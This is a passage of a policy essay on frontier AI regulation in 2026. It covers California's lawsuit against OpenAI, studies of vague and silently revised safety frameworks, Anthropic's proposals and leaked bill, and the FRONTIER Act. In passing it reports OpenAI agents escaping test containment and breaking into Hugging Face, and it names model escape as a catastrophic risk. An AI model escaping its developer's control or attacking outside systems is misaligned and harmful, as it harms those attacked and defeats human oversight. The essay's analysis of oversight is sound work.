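The most telling allegation for a disclosure law is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing. It acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

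These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July and had strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The 80 incidents may also vary greatly in seriousness.

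The suit gives some support to Anthropic's approach. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's testing differed from what it told the public, which is close to the offence Anthropic wanted to create. When a company publishes its safety practices, a prosecutor can hold it to them. But California could make that argument under a general law against deceptive business practices, and did so only after the models had attacked someone.

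Plaintiffs can also use a company's published warnings against it. The same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' statements about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suits like this make disclosure more powerful, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to want less disclosure.

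### How firm the published promises are

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was over one unclear sentence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments were common. For the paper, researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies just before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores.

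Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

The low scores are not very surprising, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods and AI companies have not. The 54% figure is more useful because it depends only on what other AI companies had already put in writing. It suggests that many companies could promise much more without inventing anything.

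Companies also rewrite their frameworks, as SB 53 allows. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would learn from a company's own account of its changes. The study covered every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be retrieved and followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

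Zhu sorted the material changes into three groups. The company's account might announce a change and its direction, mention the subject without making the change clear, or leave it out. If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers in these groups, the share of silent changes is

- (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*) on the strict measure;
- *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*) on the lenient one.

On the strict measure, which counts a change as silent if the company only hinted at it, 64% of material changes were silent. On the looser measure, 30% were. In their accounts, the companies therefore properly disclosed 36 of every 100 material changes, hinted at 34 and left out 30. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

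SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu concludes that readers need such a list to hold the company to its commitments.

A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the study's first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the rules, was the only person to check it. The model's repeated runs agreed well with one another but could share the same errors. Zhu's individual corrections, though, tended to make the companies look better. The collection also starts before 2026, so the rates do not measure compliance with SB 53.

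Neither study can show what companies do. A company with a vague framework may have careful engineers, one with an excellent framework may ignore it, and one that deletes a promise may go on keeping it. Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's framework that its test environment would fail to contain its models, because finding that out in advance would have required inspecting the environment.

### Anthropic's own revision

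Anthropic had wanted a law partly to stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures. An early test came in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic itself dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Anthropic's argument is correct in a narrow sense, because the company did not withdraw its disclosure. It published the new policy and, as Zhu notes, has published a redline, a copy with every textual change marked, for each revision of the RSP since version 2.2. A redline is the most complete kind of account in the study. When Zhu traced the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes. A reader with only Anthropic's other notes would have missed two of them on the strict measure.

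But Anthropic did withdraw the promise to pause, and SB 53 did nothing to prevent this. The law binds Anthropic to its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), not to the RSP. Even if the promise had been in the FCF, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification. The redline was also Anthropic's own choice, so the episode is weak evidence of what a more secretive company would do under the same law.

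Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, because a company that could never change its framework would promise very little. But the change does not seem peculiar to Anthropic. KQED reported that the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Publicity evidently was not enough to deter them.

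The FCF supports Anthropic's argument less well. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the FCF, so readers can't check the changelog's account of what changed. The 2025 outline would also have allowed this, because it required companies to retain old versions but not to keep them public.

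### What California has yet to settle

Ziosi and twelve co-authors are more hopeful about SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks remain uncertain, and as a "critical first step" that has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They also list basic choices California still faces in carrying it out, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

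The paper is well informed, but its writers are not entirely detached. The lead author, Scott Singer, helped write the 2025 working group report that SB 53 grew out of. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

According to the Carnegie report, the approach trusts companies to manage their risks and gives government the power to verify what they claim. SB 53 clearly relies on that trust, but its provisions for verification are weaker. The legislature removed the audits in September 2025, and the attorney general had to use a subpoena to learn about OpenAI's incidents. The report accepts that more is necessary and calls on California to expand its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate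 AI research.

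## Anthropic's 2026 proposals and the dispute over whether disclosure is enough

### When disclosure changes behavior

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied eighteen disclosure rules, covering subjects from food labels to company accounts. They called the approach targeted transparency, in which a government makes organizations publish particular facts to reduce a particular risk. It works only if people can understand the information and act on it when they make a decision, and if the organization then notices what people are doing and cares enough to change.

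The hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants are one of the successes the book describes. When a diner sees a C and walks on, the owner loses a sale. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did much worse, because there was nothing people could do in response to a change from yellow to orange.

Frontier AI is a hard case for disclosure. When a system card reports a model's score on a virology test, most readers can't tell whether the score is alarming. They also can't repeat the test, which may require specialists and a version of the model without its safeguards. Even a customer who understood the score would have little reason to switch to another model, since most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers. And while restaurants are graded by an inspector, an AI developer chooses its own tests and writes up the results. Amodei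 conceded this in September 2026, writing that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Disclosure therefore depends on a few expert readers, such as watchdogs, journalists, employees and legislative staff. They can do a lot, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's releases with the company's promises. But to change a company's behavior, they have to embarrass it or persuade a government to act, because they can't just buy from a competitor.

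The case for starting with disclosure is still good. As Anthropic argued in 2025, tests soon go out of date, and published evidence can guide later rules. A disclosure law also does less harm if lawmakers get it wrong. A useless reporting requirement wastes some staff time, whereas a badly designed licensing system could keep a useful model off the market and still miss the real danger.

But evidence can guide later rules only if someone writes them in time. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He worried that governments' early actions were already at least a year behind the technology. He also admitted that Anthropic had settled for disclosure partly for political reasons, saying that such measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

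A more basic problem, which better reporting can't fix, is that a company could truthfully publish that its model gives novices serious help with a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still comply with a law that requires only disclosure. Only fear of how readers would react might stop it.

### The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that the time for stricter rules had come. Its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government, keeps the published safety frameworks, the system cards and the ban on lying from the 2025 proposal. To these Anthropic added:

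- a public risk report at least every six months, covering the models a company offers to others and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- reports of critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days;
- regular review by at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment;
- a security program against outside attackers and disloyal insiders, including staged break-ins to test it;
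- civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue;
- several options for letting the government block or deter the release of dangerous models.

The framework applies to developers who train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It therefore covers the invented developers B (if its revenue comes from AI) and C, but not A. In practice, it covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

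Anthropic changed its position because of what models could now do, and did not argue that companies had disclosed too little. Its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic made its proposals a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei now compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

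Independent evaluation is the most important addition for anyone who doubts what companies write about themselves. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and ask it questions. The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Readers could see whether an independent expert accepted the company's conclusion without having to understand the virology test themselves.

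However, each developer would hire its own evaluator, and Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop around for the most lenient one. It also acknowledged that a mature evaluation industry did not yet exist. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, and that pooled funding could keep evaluators financially independent. Anthropic presented these as ideas for governments to explore, not firm requirements.

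Anthropic was also tentative about blocking models. In its main option, an agency could act if a company had not completed its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the company or its evaluator found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. That last ground had no equivalent in the 2025 proposal, and under it a company could break the law even if it kept every promise and described its conduct truthfully. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

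The incident rules are weaker. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which improves on SB 53, but a loss of control would count only if it caused death or bodily injury. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition either.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. The accusation is stronger against these proposals than against the 2025 outline, because paying for evaluators and security programs costs more than publishing documents. But the thresholds still exempt start-ups until they earn or spend on a very large scale.

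### Audits in Illinois and in Congress

Anthropic supported three state laws that lie between pure disclosure and this kind of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had cut a similar requirement from SB 53.

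An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would catch broken commitments, but it would not address a framework that requires too little. Suppose a developer commits only to giving each new model a short multiple-choice quiz on virology. An auditor checking compliance will confirm that the company gave the quiz. An auditor judging whether the framework is adequate can object that a quiz does not show whether the model could help someone in a laboratory.

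The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, provides for both. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large frontier developers would have to publish a framework and have their compliance with it audited every year. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would also continually assess whether very large developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

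The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), this official would have 180 days to write each of several rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and a licensing system for the verifiers. Minimum requirements would fill the largest gap in SB 53 and Anthropic's 2025 outline, both of which let a company promise very little. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so on that wording the bill might have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

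An official with these duties would need expert staff. LawAI notes that the discussion draft that preceded the bill put a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of auditing and authorized $100 million a year for it.

The FRONTIER Act is less strict than Anthropic's framework about which models it covers. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Developer B would still not be covered unless it trained its model much further.

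### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. The Standard reported, in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, that a company spokesperson told AFP the bill "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

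| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must be qualified and independent; licensing and government ratings are options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | Need a license from the Under Secretary to assess very large developers |
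| Blocking a model | Several options, including lawsuits and temporary orders | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The secretary of commerce can issue an emergency order |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews the scope yearly and might make some rules | Only Congress could set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | The Under Secretary has limited power to make rules |
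| State laws | Preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Preempts state frontier laws and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Preempts state frontier laws, but without the ban on state suspensions |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the draft's lack of standards for evaluators. He expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft does require an evaluator to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But a company that wanted to avoid such a report could hire an evaluator unlikely to find anything. Anthropic had itself warned about evaluator shopping four months earlier, so the omission of standards is hard to defend.

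Under the draft, the Commerce Department could get a model blocked only if it showed a judge that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

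Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than it seems, since a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass casualties would almost certainly consider that harm anyway. The word "imminent" looks like the bigger obstacle, because a model that can help design a weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone can prove that an attack is close.

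The FRONTIER Act has the same obstacle, because its emergency power also requires an imminent risk. According to the policy tracker PolicyRisk, it also uses nearly the same figures for deaths and damage. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft requires the secretary to win in court before acting, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first.

Both bills would replace state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace Illinois's planned audits with federal ones, and its Under Secretary could tighten some of the rules later. Under Anthropic's draft, stricter rules would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a federal law that overrides many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The criticism is awkward for Anthropic, which has argued since 2025 that fixed technical rules soon go out of date.

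Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and its handling of containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

### The fear of government abuse

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court test on X. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

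Anthropic has good reason to worry about an unchecked government power to suspend models. By June it was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz adds that the government can already force a model offline in practice, and cites Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the first case. An official with unchecked power could use it to punish a company for its politics. The official might not have to issue an order, because the threat of one could be enough to win concessions, and a court can't easily review a threat.

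Critics take this seriously but think Anthropic gave it too much weight. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, through a formal process that a company could quickly challenge. He rejects Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace hazards because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also notes that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

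Mowshowitz's argument is stronger in real emergencies. If the government wrongly suspends a model for a week, the developer and users can usually recover from the loss, but a catastrophe may be irreversible. However, his argument holds only if a court can quickly end a bad order. Anthropic's June framework had already suggested a compromise: an agency could impose a measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would let the government act quickly without leaving the final decision to the official who issued the order.

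It is also unclear how much the court test would protect Anthropic. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If so, an administration that wanted to punish a company might use those powers instead. An administration trying to stop a dangerous model through the new law would still face the harder test.

Cimino promised to revise the section on preemption to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He was also open to discussing the thresholds and the court test, but made no specific commitment on either. He defended some preemption as politically necessary because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit state regulation.

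Amodei moved further in November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he listed five elements of effective legislation:

- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its employees;
- a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors;
- measures to govern the overall pace of frontier development.

Embedded evaluators would address the problem he had conceded in September, since the company would no longer be the only one deciding what outsiders learn. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily. The speed limit would go beyond disclosure and control over releases, because it would restrict how a company develops its models.

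He also took a firmer line on preemption than the leaked draft had, writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

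Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's text was a draft for discussion, and Amodei described his November principles as an "early outline". The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so supporters of either approach will probably have to start again with a new majority.
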